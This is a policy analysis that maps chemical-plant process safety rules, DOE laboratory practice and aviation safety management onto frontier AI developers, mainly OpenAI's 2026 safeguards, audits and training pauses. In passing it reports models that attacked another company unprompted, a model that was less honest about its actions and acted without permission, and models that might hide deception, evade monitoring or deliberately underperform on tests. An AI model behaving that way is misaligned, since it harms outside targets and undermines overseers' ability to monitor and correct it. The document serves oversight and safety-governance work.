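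The equivalent of a chemical process would be any work with a highly capable model, whether training it, testing it, letting staff use it or selling access to it. Many of the safeguards OpenAI introduced in 2026 concern reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, often with software tools, and a grading program rewards successful attempts. In July, models that OpenAI was testing attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, without human direction, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*.

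Several of OpenAI's documents are detailed enough to compare with the elements. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to satisfy California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, and published it in May, before the attack. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes new safeguards and a pause in training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, adds guidelines on what a developer should document before continuing a large reinforcement learning run. These are the company's own accounts of itself. On the scale that aviation regulators use, they are evidence that an arrangement is present, but an inspector would still have to find out whether staff follow it.

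| Element | Counterpart at an AI developer | Record an inspector would ask for | What OpenAI does or proposes | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee participation | Researchers and engineers join risk reviews and can read them | Participation plan; objections and replies | Dissents before a run (proposed) | Little change |
| Process safety information | File on the model, its tools and its safeguards | Capability results, list of tools, change log | Model reports and system cards | New content |
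| Process hazard analysis | Study of how the model could cause severe harm | Scenarios, controls, unresolved recommendations | Risk tiers; safety cases (proposed) | New content |
| Operating procedures | Limits on a run, and instructions for stopping it | Limits, alert times, names of people who can stop it | A 30-minute limit for settling the gravest alerts | New content |
| Training | Courses for staff who start, watch and stop runs | Names, dates, how the firm checked understanding | Regular training, listed under security | Little change |
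| Contractors | Outside evaluators, data suppliers, cloud providers | Hazard notices, agreed test settings | Screening and training | Little change |
| Pre-startup safety review | Check before a new or changed run, or wider use | Review dated before the start | Safety review at each stage | New content |
| Mechanical integrity | Tests of isolation, monitoring and access controls | Date, tester, version tested, result | Continuous attack tests | New content |
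| Hot work permit | Permit for a brief, risky activity | Permit naming the model and dates | Safety analysis before some attack tests (proposed) | Thin |
| Management of change | Review of changes to training, tools or safeguards | File settling the five points | Approval by several leaders (proposed) | Little change |
| Incident investigation | The same, with logs as the main evidence | Report, and proof of the repairs | Search for root causes | Little change |
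| Emergency planning | Stopping models and warning outsiders | Plan and results of drills | Incident response plan | Little change |
| Compliance audits | The same | Latest two reports and the corrections | Yearly assessment; outside assessors since November | Little change |
| Trade secrets | Safety staff and auditors can see secret model details | Requests for information, and refusals | Access according to what each assessment needs | Little change |

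### Elements that carry over with little change

Incident investigation would need the fewest changes, and an AI developer could use the same form of report. Under PSM, according to eCFR, the team's report gives the date of the incident, the date the investigation began, what happened, the contributing factors and any recommendations. The firm then reviews it with the staff whose work it affects. PSM makes the report mandatory. In its framework, OpenAI promises to determine an incident's root cause, scope and impact, but says only that it "may" hold a retrospective if needed. OpenAI promised a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and published it in August. An inspector would also want the internal list of recommendations, with a name and a date beside each, because American refineries often identified problems and then left them unresolved.

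PSM's 48-hour deadline for starting an investigation runs from the incident. Plant staff notice an explosion immediately, but a developer may learn of a model's unauthorised action days later from its logs, so the deadline would have to run from discovery. Investigators would also depend almost entirely on those logs. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends tamper-proof storage for records of what its agents did, to make it harder for the agents to hide their actions.

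Developers would also have to agree on what counts as a near miss. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wanted OpenAI to treat a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, but did not find this in OpenAI's guidelines. PSM already covers events that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release. Applied to AI, that wording would include a blocked attempt that could have caused severe harm, but probably not an intention the model did not act on.

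The contractor element requires the plant to tell a contractor about the hazards, and the contractor to train its workers, follow the plant's safety rules and warn the plant about hazards its own work creates. Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed misconfigured outside evaluations of their models in 2026. When two companies set up a test together, each may assume that the other has checked the settings. If both signed a list of agreed settings before the test started, it would be clear who was responsible, and an inspector could compare the list with the logs. In its framework, OpenAI describes screening and training contractors' staff, but not how it judges whether a contractor is competent to test a dangerous model.

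Staff training needs a record of who attended, when, and how the firm checked that they understood. OpenAI mentions regular training as a protection against insiders who might misuse their access. An inspector would be more interested in the engineer on call overnight, and could ask them what to do when an alert arrives and whether they need permission to pause an expensive run.

A developer's emergency plan would have to extend further than PSM requires, because PSM's plan covers only the plant. An AI incident may cause harm on another organisation's network, and the developer then has to know whom to call. OpenAI has notified more than 100 institutions about its agents, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Its incident response plan sets out how to judge severity, alert internal teams and report to authorities. Evidence of rehearsals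 is harder to find. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* welcomed the promise of "safety drills" in the company's first policy on dangerous capabilities, but OpenAI does not mention drills in its 2026 governance framework. An inspector would ask when the last drill took place and what went wrong in it.

OpenAI assesses its framework at least every twelve months, while PSM allows up to three years between audits. A PSM audit, however, has to establish both whether procedures are adequate and whether staff follow them. OpenAI's assessment mainly covers whether the framework is adequate or needs updating, though for the EU code the company also promises a plan to correct any breaches it finds.

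On 16 November OpenAI went further and signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months, or two person-years. They will look for evidence on four claims:

- training did not reward models for working against the company;
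- demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it while staff were using them;
- staff could detect the reasoning behind it.

An ordinary compliance audit would not reach most of these questions.

The agreement also tests the trade secrets element, which bars a plant from withholding secret information from its auditors. OpenAI gives assessors the access each evaluation needs. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but can't ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which is a useful safeguard. thezvi still considers the arrangement weaker than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

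Employee participation might matter more at an AI developer than at a plant, because the staff who train a model are often the only people who understand it. OpenAI's guidelines include dissents in the form of "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that a run has gone badly and write down why. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and then resigned, argues that the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. This is one former employee's view, and OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. An inspector could check his claim against a file of dissents that included the answers to them and any resulting delays.

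### Elements that need new contents

A plant must complete its process safety information before it analyses any hazards. This works because a chemist can look up a solvent's boiling point before anyone builds the reactor. A developer learns what a model can do by training it, so it has to develop the safety information and the hazard analysis together. OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools or prompting may later get more out of it.

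Some entries in the file have fairly close equivalents. Capability results would replace toxicity data, and the maximum number of copies allowed to run with tools could replace the maximum intended inventory. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable widely released model, is a published safety summary with a dated change log (OpenAI, 2026). On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix about always-on agents that run on Astra. The model was the same but its use had changed, and a plant would have to record the same kind of change when it began making a new product in an old reactor.

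For the hazard analysis, a team could adapt the hazard and operability study. Instead of asking what happens if there is too much flow or too little pressure, the team would ask what happens if the model has more access, more time or less supervision than intended. The method is weaker here because a model, unlike a reactor with its limited number of failure modes, may go wrong in a way nobody listed. thezvi has the same worry about safety guidelines that rely on listing risks.

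OpenAI's proposed answer is the safety case, which engineers in aviation and nuclear power already use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A hazard analysis lists scenarios and controls, but a safety case also has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an inspector can look for the weakest step in that argument. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI companies can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

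The probabilities in such an argument are easy to get wrong. OpenAI's layers of protection include isolation, monitoring and alignment (training the model to behave as intended). Suppose each of these three layers fails to stop a dangerous action one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a thousand attempts. But a model capable enough to defeat one layer may also be able to defeat the others, in which case the true figure could be close to one in ten, a hundred times higher. A developer that multiplies the three numbers needs evidence that the failures are independent, and an inspector should ask for it first.

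Operating procedures at a plant contain safe limits, the steps for correcting a deviation, and the conditions for an emergency shutdown. OpenAI has started to set comparable limits for training. Its August rules cover reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at or above a certain capability. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, on-call staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both periods run out, a model that uses a tool every ten seconds could act 360 times in that hour, so an inspector might reasonably ask for automatic pauses. OpenAI's September guidelines include an automatic pause for alerts that nobody answers in time.

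They also suggest tracking whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and blocking a run if that recognition rises above a set level. This is closer to a temperature limit, but the developer has to choose the level itself.

Mechanical integrity would change the most. PSM requires a plant to record the date of each equipment test, the tester's name, the serial number and the result, and a developer could keep the same record for isolation and monitoring systems. A plant retests a relief valve because the valve corrodes, but a developer would retest a monitoring system because the model it monitors may become more capable every week. Last month's pass may therefore no longer count, and a maintenance schedule based on a manufacturer's advice would not help the developer decide when to retest.

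OpenAI, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), reports that teams of its strongest models continually try to get past the company's containment. That is a sensible way to keep up with improving models, although it will miss weaknesses that the attacking models can't find. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers, which gives a developer under pressure a reason to monitor less.

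### Hot work

Welding near a chemical process requires a permit that confirms the fire precautions are in place, gives the authorised dates and identifies the object to be welded. The plant keeps the permit until the job is finished. The nearest AI equivalent of welding is a short, deliberately risky activity, such as testing a model with one of its safeguards turned off. OpenAI recommends a safety analysis before using models from unfinished training runs to attack its own containment. That analysis serves the same purpose as the permit.

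Hot work permits have only a weak counterpart at an AI developer, because anyone can recognise a welding torch, while a developer would have to define which tests count as risky. It could handle most of those tests as temporary changes instead. A one-page permit would still be useful because it would set an end date. Without that date, a safeguard that somebody turned off for an afternoon could stay off for a month.

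### New tools for a model in training

An imaginary developer is training a model that can run code in an isolated environment. Its researchers want to add two tools, one to search a stored copy of the web and one to install software from an internal library. The model now uses tools 2 million times a day. Monitoring flags one use in 100,000 as serious, so on-call staff receive 20 alerts a day. Each alert takes half an hour to settle, so the alerts take ten hours a day, and one team working in shifts covers all 24 hours.

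A newer version of the existing code tool would be a replacement in kind if it met the same specification. The two new tools do not meet that specification, so PSM's management-of-change element would require the developer to address the five points before connecting them.

In the technical basis, the researchers would explain what the model should learn from the tools and show results from a small trial. They should also say why a stored copy of the web is enough. After the July attack, OpenAI decided to train its frontier models without live internet access, so a proposal for a live connection would need a much stronger justification.

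Answering the safety question takes arithmetic, as it did for the catalyst at the resin plant. If the new tools triple the model's activity to 6 million uses a day, alerts rise to 60 a day and take 30 hours to settle. The team has only 24, so the backlog would grow by 12 alerts a day. Staff would either pause the run constantly or begin to dismiss alerts without looking properly. The developer could add a second team or keep the model below 4.8 million uses a day, where alerts would take up all 24 hours. This assumes that the new tools trigger alerts at the old rate per use, which the small trial would have to test.

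The developer then updates its operating procedures to reflect that answer. It writes the cap into the instructions, adds the second team to the rota if it has chosen that option, and describes normal use of the new tools so that staff can recognise abnormal use.

The time period for a change is harder to set for a developer than for a plant. If a two-month trial of a catalyst fails, the plant can go back to the old one. A model trained with new tools keeps what it has learned after the developer disconnects them. The developer therefore has to save a copy of the model before the change and be willing to return to it. It must also know where the later versions went. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, such as producing data or grading other models.

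For authorisation, IT之家 reports that OpenAI's guidelines have the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the safety case, and any one of them can veto the run. This is stricter than PSM's requirement that a firm settle who must approve a change. Their independence is less certain. In July OpenAI placed its safety teams under a vice-president responsible for both research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The company argued that this gave safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions. That may be true, but a head of safety whose manager also wants the research finished will find a veto harder to use.

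Because the new tools change the information on file about the process, the developer would also need a pre-startup review. PSM's four checks translate as follows:

1. **Construction matches the design.** Someone tries out what the model can reach with the new tools, instead of reading the settings.
2. **Procedures are in place and adequate.** The cap works, and the alert instructions cover both tools.
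3. **The change review is complete.** The five points have answers, and any conditions that the approvers set have been met before the start.
4. **Training is complete.** Every person on the on-call rota has practised pausing this run.

A modified plant does not need a new hazard analysis until its next five-yearly revalidation. That wait would be too long for an AI developer, since a model may be modified many times in one year. A short study of each new tool would be a reasonable substitute.

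### Paused and restarted training runs

OpenAI carried out a shutdown and startup in 2026. Right after the July attack, it paused the use of frontier models in its research computing clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each activity separately to decide whether it could safely resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. That run, or one of similar size, restarted on 28 August after the company added new controls, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*.

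A careful pre-startup review would require going through the activities one at a time. But PSM also requires a plant to have written steps for starting up after an emergency shutdown, as a separate phase of operation. OpenAI has said that it defined its stronger security requirements over the weeks after the pause began, which was probably unavoidable the first time. An inspector would now ask whether the conditions for a restart are on file before the next pause, because a company that writes them while an expensive run stands idle will be tempted to make them too lenient. For the shutdown itself, OpenAI has added Control Room, a tool that tracks and stops AI workloads, according to its *Safety* news page.

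Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the August slowdown on Astra might be the first public example of a frontier developer holding back a model specifically because of cyber risks. OpenAI paused again in September after another incident, and that month it also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, that model had been less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to proceed without permission.

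Decisions that cost a firm money are among the better evidence that its safety system works. The cancelled release is weaker evidence than it looks. Altman described it as a normal decision about a model that would not have been good for users, and a company might drop a bad product for commercial reasons alone. The training pauses are stronger evidence, although both followed incidents. An inspector would learn more from a pause prompted by the company's own review before anything went wrong.

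### No agreed engineering practice

OSHA can judge a relief valve against an outside code, but AI developers have outside standards for only some of their work. OpenAI has its information security certified against an international standard, ISO 27001, and undergoes separate audits of its controls, so an inspector would have a standard for judging its protection of model weights. OpenAI also cites ISO 42001 and the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which cover how an organisation manages AI in general. An inspector could not use either to determine whether a test for deception is any good or how much isolation a highly capable model needs.

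The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that progress in AI had outpaced several practices for managing its risks. The institute wants to help establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and says it is not trying to impose requirements. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi. That would repeat the arrangement in oil refining, where the industry's association publishes codes that OSHA applies to its members. It would also be open to a stronger objection than the refining arrangement, because three large competitors could write rules that suit their own methods.

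An inspector does not have to wait for finished codes. OSHA accepts recognised technical reports as good practice, and under its guidelines a plant whose technology requires it to depart from the codes should document that its design suits its purpose. AI regulators could start with a similar documentation duty and require written reasons for every important safeguard. They could then compare each developer's safeguards with common practice. OpenAI, for example, now considers training without live internet access the responsible approach. One company's opinion does not establish common practice, but if three others trained this way and published their reasons, an inspector could ask a fifth why it had not.

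That method can mislead when companies share a mistake. Engineers trust pressure-vessel codes because the industry has long experience of how vessels perform and fail. A safeguard has no comparable record if every AI developer adopted it only last year.

### No quantity that tracks the hazard

PSM applies to plants that hold at least 1,500 pounds of chlorine. Inspectors can check the quantity with a gauge, and it is a good measure of the hazard because a tank with twice as much gas can release twice as much. AI laws base their thresholds on the number of computing operations used to train a model, which officials can count almost as easily. But a model's danger is not proportional to that number. Better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations, and a model with many tools can do more harm than an identical one without them.

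Unlike PSM's threshold, the computing threshold also gives developers no incentive to reduce the hazard. Limiting a model's tools, access and number of running copies is like keeping less chlorine on site, but it doesn't change the total computing used in training.

OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a shared measure, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. If the model gives the words that come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). For four words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Under the proposal, developers would have to show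 adequate safeguards before passing successive thresholds, and would use perplexity alongside other tests to decide when a model had reached one. OpenAI has published how its own models' scores changed over time.

Perplexity takes little computation to measure and is harder to dispute than a judgement about danger. For their figures to be comparable, companies would have to use the same text and divide it into words or parts of words in the same way. The greater problem is that perplexity tracks general ability. Further training in hacking or a new set of tools can make a model much more dangerous without helping it to predict ordinary text.

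A count of running copies would measure some of what perplexity misses. Fifty copies with tool access for one day make 1,200 copy-hours, which a developer could report from its computing records. But PSM's list works because it sets a separate threshold quantity for each chemical, far lower for phosgene than for methyl chloride. Copy-hours would measure how much a model is running but not how hazardous it is.

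OpenAI's framework has three capability tiers for cyberattacks. At the lowest, a model helps about as much as public sources do or assists with known methods. At the highest, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The company assigns a model to a tier by combining test results with expert opinion, which it calls a "holistic judgment". Its tiers for loss of control remain largely exploratory, and it prefers to address harmful manipulation by monitoring models after release.

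Determining whether a model has crossed a capability threshold takes longer than reading a gauge. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and tightened its monitoring at once. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded by 1 September, 25 days later, that the model had reached the threshold. Applying the stricter safeguards as soon as the company can't rule out the higher tier is a good substitute for a measurement. However, the developer also decides when it can no longer rule the tier out, and a regulator without its own testers can't check that decision independently.

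### What published frameworks leave out

Developers' frameworks have concentrated on testing and on the conditions for stopping development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found that all of them set such conditions and scheduled tests during training and before and after release. The companies said only that they intended to explore outside or board oversight.

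These policies assign responsibility at the top more clearly than PSM, which gives executives no specific role. According to the 2025 comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Google DeepMind would send its response plan to internal councils once a model reached an alert threshold, while Anthropic would take the highest-risk cases to its board and to a separate trust. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders may approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

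| Framework | Strongest part | What it leaves out or leaves weak |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safeguards tied to capability, from the development stage for the highest level | The advisory group can be overruled by the company's leaders |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Incident response and information security | Drills, a role for staff in risk reviews, and how to judge contractors |
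| OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases | Vetoes, tamper-proof records and automatic pauses | Use of models by staff or customers |
| ISO 42001 and the NIST framework | General management of AI | Limits for dangerous capabilities |
| PSM | Fixed topics and deadlines | Theft, deliberate misuse, and harm done by the product |

OpenAI's documents fill some of one another's gaps. The company's account of its practice in November covers research, staff use and customer release, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the results, so an inspector would want to know which results the group did not review.

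The last row matters most for anyone who would copy PSM into AI law. A resin plant has no duties under PSM for resin it has shipped to customers, and the rule was written for sites where nobody wants an explosion. AI developers have to plan for thieves who want the model's weights and for customers who want help with an attack. A developer could comply with all fourteen elements during training and still release a model that gives a novice useful advice on making a biological weapon. For that risk, the developers' own frameworks, which include capability tests and limits on release, are a better starting point than PSM.

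## Whether a system built for operations fits a research organisation

A safety management system (SMS) suits a firm that does much the same thing every day. A chemical plant's operators know the process before startup, set limits for it, run it thousands of times and learn from accidents at similar plants. A frontier AI developer changes its training methods constantly, may meet a new hazard halfway through a training run, and has few past failures to analyse. If these differences are large enough, a developer could keep records for all fourteen process safety elements and still know little about what its next model will do.

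### Repeated work and first attempts

One possible model for AI companies is the high-reliability organisation, which runs a complex and dangerous operation with very few disasters. The original studies covered a nuclear power plant, an air traffic control organisation and a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that some of their habits would transfer, such as tracking failures and auditing current practices. But these organisations repeat roughly the same tasks, and a mistake is likely to cause an accident quickly, whereas feedback in AI research is much slower.

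Hospitals have tried to copy these habits, and one programme reported that serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. The author found this hard to believe, partly because the measure depends on a standard of care that can shift. Even if the figure is right, hospitals also repeat most of their work, so the result may not apply to a research organisation.

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026) makes the objection more forcefully. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. The post's author, now an AI safety researcher, used to work alongside engineers who built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles. The engineers knew exactly what a device had to do and in what conditions. Their models predicted its performance from the tolerances of its parts, and they tested those predictions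 against measurements. Nobody could write such a specification for an AI meant to found and run a company, because its value would come from doing things that nobody had thought of.

The lack of past accidents is a separate problem. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as the opinion of a former ExxonMobil engineer, points out that industrial engineers usually have years of failure data and detailed causal models, whereas AI companies have benchmarks.

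The engineer also distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare that the driver discovers only when they need it. Suppose a test catches a model deceiving its trainers, and they train it to pass the test. The model may become more honest, or it may become better at hiding its deception, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. This threatens the part of an SMS that corrects faults. A plant repairing a leaking valve doesn't face this problem, because a valve can't learn to hide its leaks.

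Procedures that don't fit the work can also do harm. Researchers who find a form pointless will skip it, and if nothing bad happens, skipping it becomes normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (2023) makes a similar prediction about AI companies, because careful work is slow and employees who don't believe in the risk will probably look for ways around the rules.

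These arguments are stronger against the idea that an SMS could prove a model safe than against using an SMS to run the company. The 2026 post treats the engineers' practices as the bare minimum for anything that must work the first time in a new situation, so their difficulty is no reason to drop them. One reply to the post suggested the methods of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, which specify the unwanted outcomes and the conditions that allow them. If lightning must not hit a device, for example, its designers have to keep it out of thunderstorms. A developer can likewise forbid live internet access during training without predicting what a model would do with it.

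Another reply proposed making AI highly reliable at narrow tasks, just as car makers make cars reliable without solving every problem that traffic causes. The author answered that a car tested only on a dry indoor track may fail in cold rain. An SMS can require a developer to record how its tests differ from real use, but it can't determine how much those differences matter.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more optimistic. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, they argue that voluntary safety schemes in aviation and nuclear power hold lessons for AI. Their recommendations are mainly for industry consortia, so they bear more on cooperation between companies than on whether an SMS suits research. The 2022 post suggested looking at aircraft design and dangerous biological research, but its author had found nothing to read on either. Regulators have applied safety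 management to both, and to government laboratories.

### Experiments at the US national laboratories

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns laboratories that study everything from particle physics to nuclear materials, and contractors run them. It established integrated safety management in 1996, according to DOE's *Analysis of Integrated Safety Management at the Activity Level* (2013). The contract clause, DOE's *Integration of environment, safety, and health into work planning and execution* (2024), requires a documented SMS that describes how the contractor will carry out five functions:

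1. define the scope of the work;
2. identify and analyse its hazards;
3. develop and implement controls;
4. perform the work within those controls;
5. provide feedback and improve.

The DOE clause fits research because it starts from a piece of work, which can be a single experiment, while OSHA's PSM rule starts from a process that keeps running. Berkeley Lab, for example, applies the five functions to the whole institution, to each division and to individual projects. The clause does not list chemicals or methods of hazard analysis. DOE and the contractor agree on the conditions for the work before it starts, and the amount of documentation depends on the hazard.

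In return for this flexibility, DOE keeps more control than OSHA has. It reviews and approves the SMS and approves updated safety objectives every year. If the contractor fails to correct a breach or causes imminent danger, DOE can stop the work without granting extra time or money. DOE has this power partly because it is the customer, and the American states that regulate AI developers are not in a comparable position.

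DOE assessors reviewed work planning and control at six laboratories between 2017 and 2019. *Lessons Learned from Assessments of Work Planning and Control* (DOE, 2019) reported that the programmes were mostly effective and that researchers did the vast majority of the observed work safely. The biggest weakness in research was poorly defined scope, which the assessors found at all six laboratories. Laboratories often wrote one document to cover many different experiments, which made it unclear which control applied to which task. At three laboratories, the documents were so unwieldy that research staff seldom consulted them except to train newcomers or complete a yearly review.

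Vague documents also made it easier for work to go beyond what they allowed. At two laboratories, researchers worked outside the written limits. During one visit, a researcher became contaminated while cleaning equipment under a document that did not permit cleaning. Oak Ridge National Laboratory dealt with the problem by requiring a separate hazard analysis for each experiment under a broad document. An AI developer could do the same for each set of training experiments instead of relying on one general safety case for "agent research".

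The assessors also found that five of the six laboratories lacked an effective way to let skilled researchers do low-hazard work with little paperwork. Three years later, DOE's *Lessons Learned from Assessments of Work Planning and Control* (2022) covered seven sites, and none of the three that were mainly research laboratories had fully solved this problem. Some sites also lacked an effective process for assessing the unintended consequences of research, the weakness that would matter most at an AI developer. One laboratory instead concentrated on unlikely but severe accidents and failed to identify the hazards of routine work.

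These reports are good evidence that research organisations can run an SMS without halting research, but weaker evidence that an SMS prevents disasters. The assessors mostly examined dangers to individual workers, such as chemical exposure and electric shock, and had no similar laboratories without an SMS for comparison.

The laboratories also took a long time to get this far. When the system was about ten years old, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2006), which oversees safety at the weapons sites, noted that DOE had committed to "revitalizing" it and correcting weaknesses in how sites used it. Berkeley Lab's *ISM in Research Labs Final Report Available* (2025) announced a review that found the laboratory was implementing the system well. *Joint DOE/LBNL ISM Assessment 2025* explains that the review focused on whether researchers know their hazards and work within the controls.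 The laboratory carried out the review with its local DOE office, so both had an interest in a good result.

DOE has since cut back other requirements, revising or cancelling about 58 directives in August 2026. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) told staff that this does not weaken integrated safety management. DOE's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) says the purpose is to give scientists more time for their work, and cites more than thirty years of outside recommendations about needless complexity. The order that sets the safety management policy, DOE's *Integrated Safety Management* (2011), is still among the directives that bind Fermilab, which are listed in its *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*. It is too early to say how the lighter rules will affect safety.

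### Chemical and biological laboratories

OSHA wrote a separate standard for chemical laboratories in 1990, 29 CFR 1910.1450, because its rules for individual substances suited factories that use a few chemicals in large amounts, whereas a university chemist may use dozens in a week, a few grams at a time. It requires employers to write a chemical hygiene plan, put a qualified person in charge of it, decide which experiments need approval in advance, and review the plan at least once a year. The standard applies only to work on a scale that one person can handle easily and safely, and excludes commercial production.

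It also requires the employer to assume that an experimental by-product of unknown composition is hazardous. The AI equivalent would be to treat a model as dangerous until tests have ruled that out, as OpenAI did when it could not exclude critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

An explosion at Texas Tech University in January 2010 showed the limits of OSHA's laboratory standard. According to the Chemical Safety Board's investigation, the laboratory had an informal limit of 100 milligrams for an energetic compound, but two students made about 10 grams, a hundred times as much. One of them lost three fingers. The board noted that the standard covers the health effects of chemical exposure, not physical hazards such as explosions. A lighter rule for small experiments works only if they stay small, and an AI researcher can make an experiment a hundred times larger just by starting more copies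 of a model.

Laboratories that handle pathogens match their precautions to the organism and the procedure. The US biosafety manual, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes four levels of containment. At institutions that receive NIH money for research on recombinant DNA, a biosafety committee must approve many experiments before they begin. The committee must have at least five members, including two from outside the institution. ISO 35001, an international standard from 2019, adds the usual parts of a management system, including audits and management review. The main adaptation to research is that the committee reviews proposed experiments, so a new question brings a new review even if the laboratory has just passed one.

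Even a leading institution can bypass this system. In June 2014 a CDC laboratory was testing a new way to identify dangerous bacteria. Its staff used a method that may not have killed all the anthrax, then sent samples to laboratories with less containment. About 75 employees may have been exposed, though none became ill. The CDC's investigation found that the staff had no approved written plan for the study. As at the DOE laboratories, the failure came when researchers did something new under arrangements made for something else. One incident can't show how often this happens, and the number of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how many experiments ended safely.

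### Aircraft design

The FAA kept the same four components when it extended its SMS rules from airlines to companies that design aircraft. An industry committee had advised it in 2014 to make the requirements for design and production consistent with those for airlines. The FAA's main addition was the organisational system description, which has to cover design work. European SMS rules for design organisations have applied since March 2023.

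A designer's work resembles an AI developer's more than an airline's does, because it consists of solving new problems, and a mistake may not show until the product is in use. But there is little evidence yet on whether an SMS helps designers. As of October 2023, 30 American design and production companies had joined the FAA's voluntary programme, and only five had an accepted SMS. The FAA calls the evidence from its volunteers "anecdotal".

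The FAA also approves each aircraft design separately, by issuing a type certificate. AI developers have no equivalent, so an SMS copied from aviation would have to do more on its own.

### How far a model can change between reviews

PSM's intervals, three years for audits and five for hazard analyses, suit a reactor that changes slowly. One measure of change in AI models is the length of task they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In 2026 Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both estimated that this length was doubling about every four months. At that rate it would double nine times between audits and fifteen times between hazard analyses.

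| Time between reviews | Doublings, at one every 4 months | Growth in task length | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.75 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 3 | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 years | 9 | 512 times | 35 times |
| 5 years | 15 | 32,768 times | 380 times |

These figures are only an illustration. A model that can handle a 16-hour task today would handle an 8,192-hour task in three years, or about four years of one person's work, and nobody has evidence that the trend will last that long. METR, whose tests supply much of the data, considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Task length is also only a rough guide to danger. Still, the last column shows that the chemical industry's audit intervals would be too long even if the trend were slower, because the length of task a model can handle could grow 35-fold in the three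 years between audits.

A developer could instead review its hazards each time the task length doubles. This would mean nine reviews in three years at the current pace, or three if doubling slowed to once a year. The regulator would not have to guess the pace in advance. If the developer measured its models monthly, the task length would grow by at most about 19% between a doubling and the measurement that detected it.

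Frequent reviews would take a lot of time. The most complex hazard analyses take 32 days on average, according to the American Chemistry Council, so fifteen in five years would take 480 days. A developer would have to limit each review to what had changed and repeat the full study less often.

Reviewing every significant change, as PSM already requires, can miss a series of small ones. If a developer reviews only updates that improve a model by 10% or more, twelve updates of 6% each would double the model's ability without a review. A capability trigger would catch this, but it would miss a model that stays the same while staff give it more tools or less supervision. It might also fail if a model recognised the test and did badly on purpose. A change trigger doesn't depend on test scores, so the two work better together.

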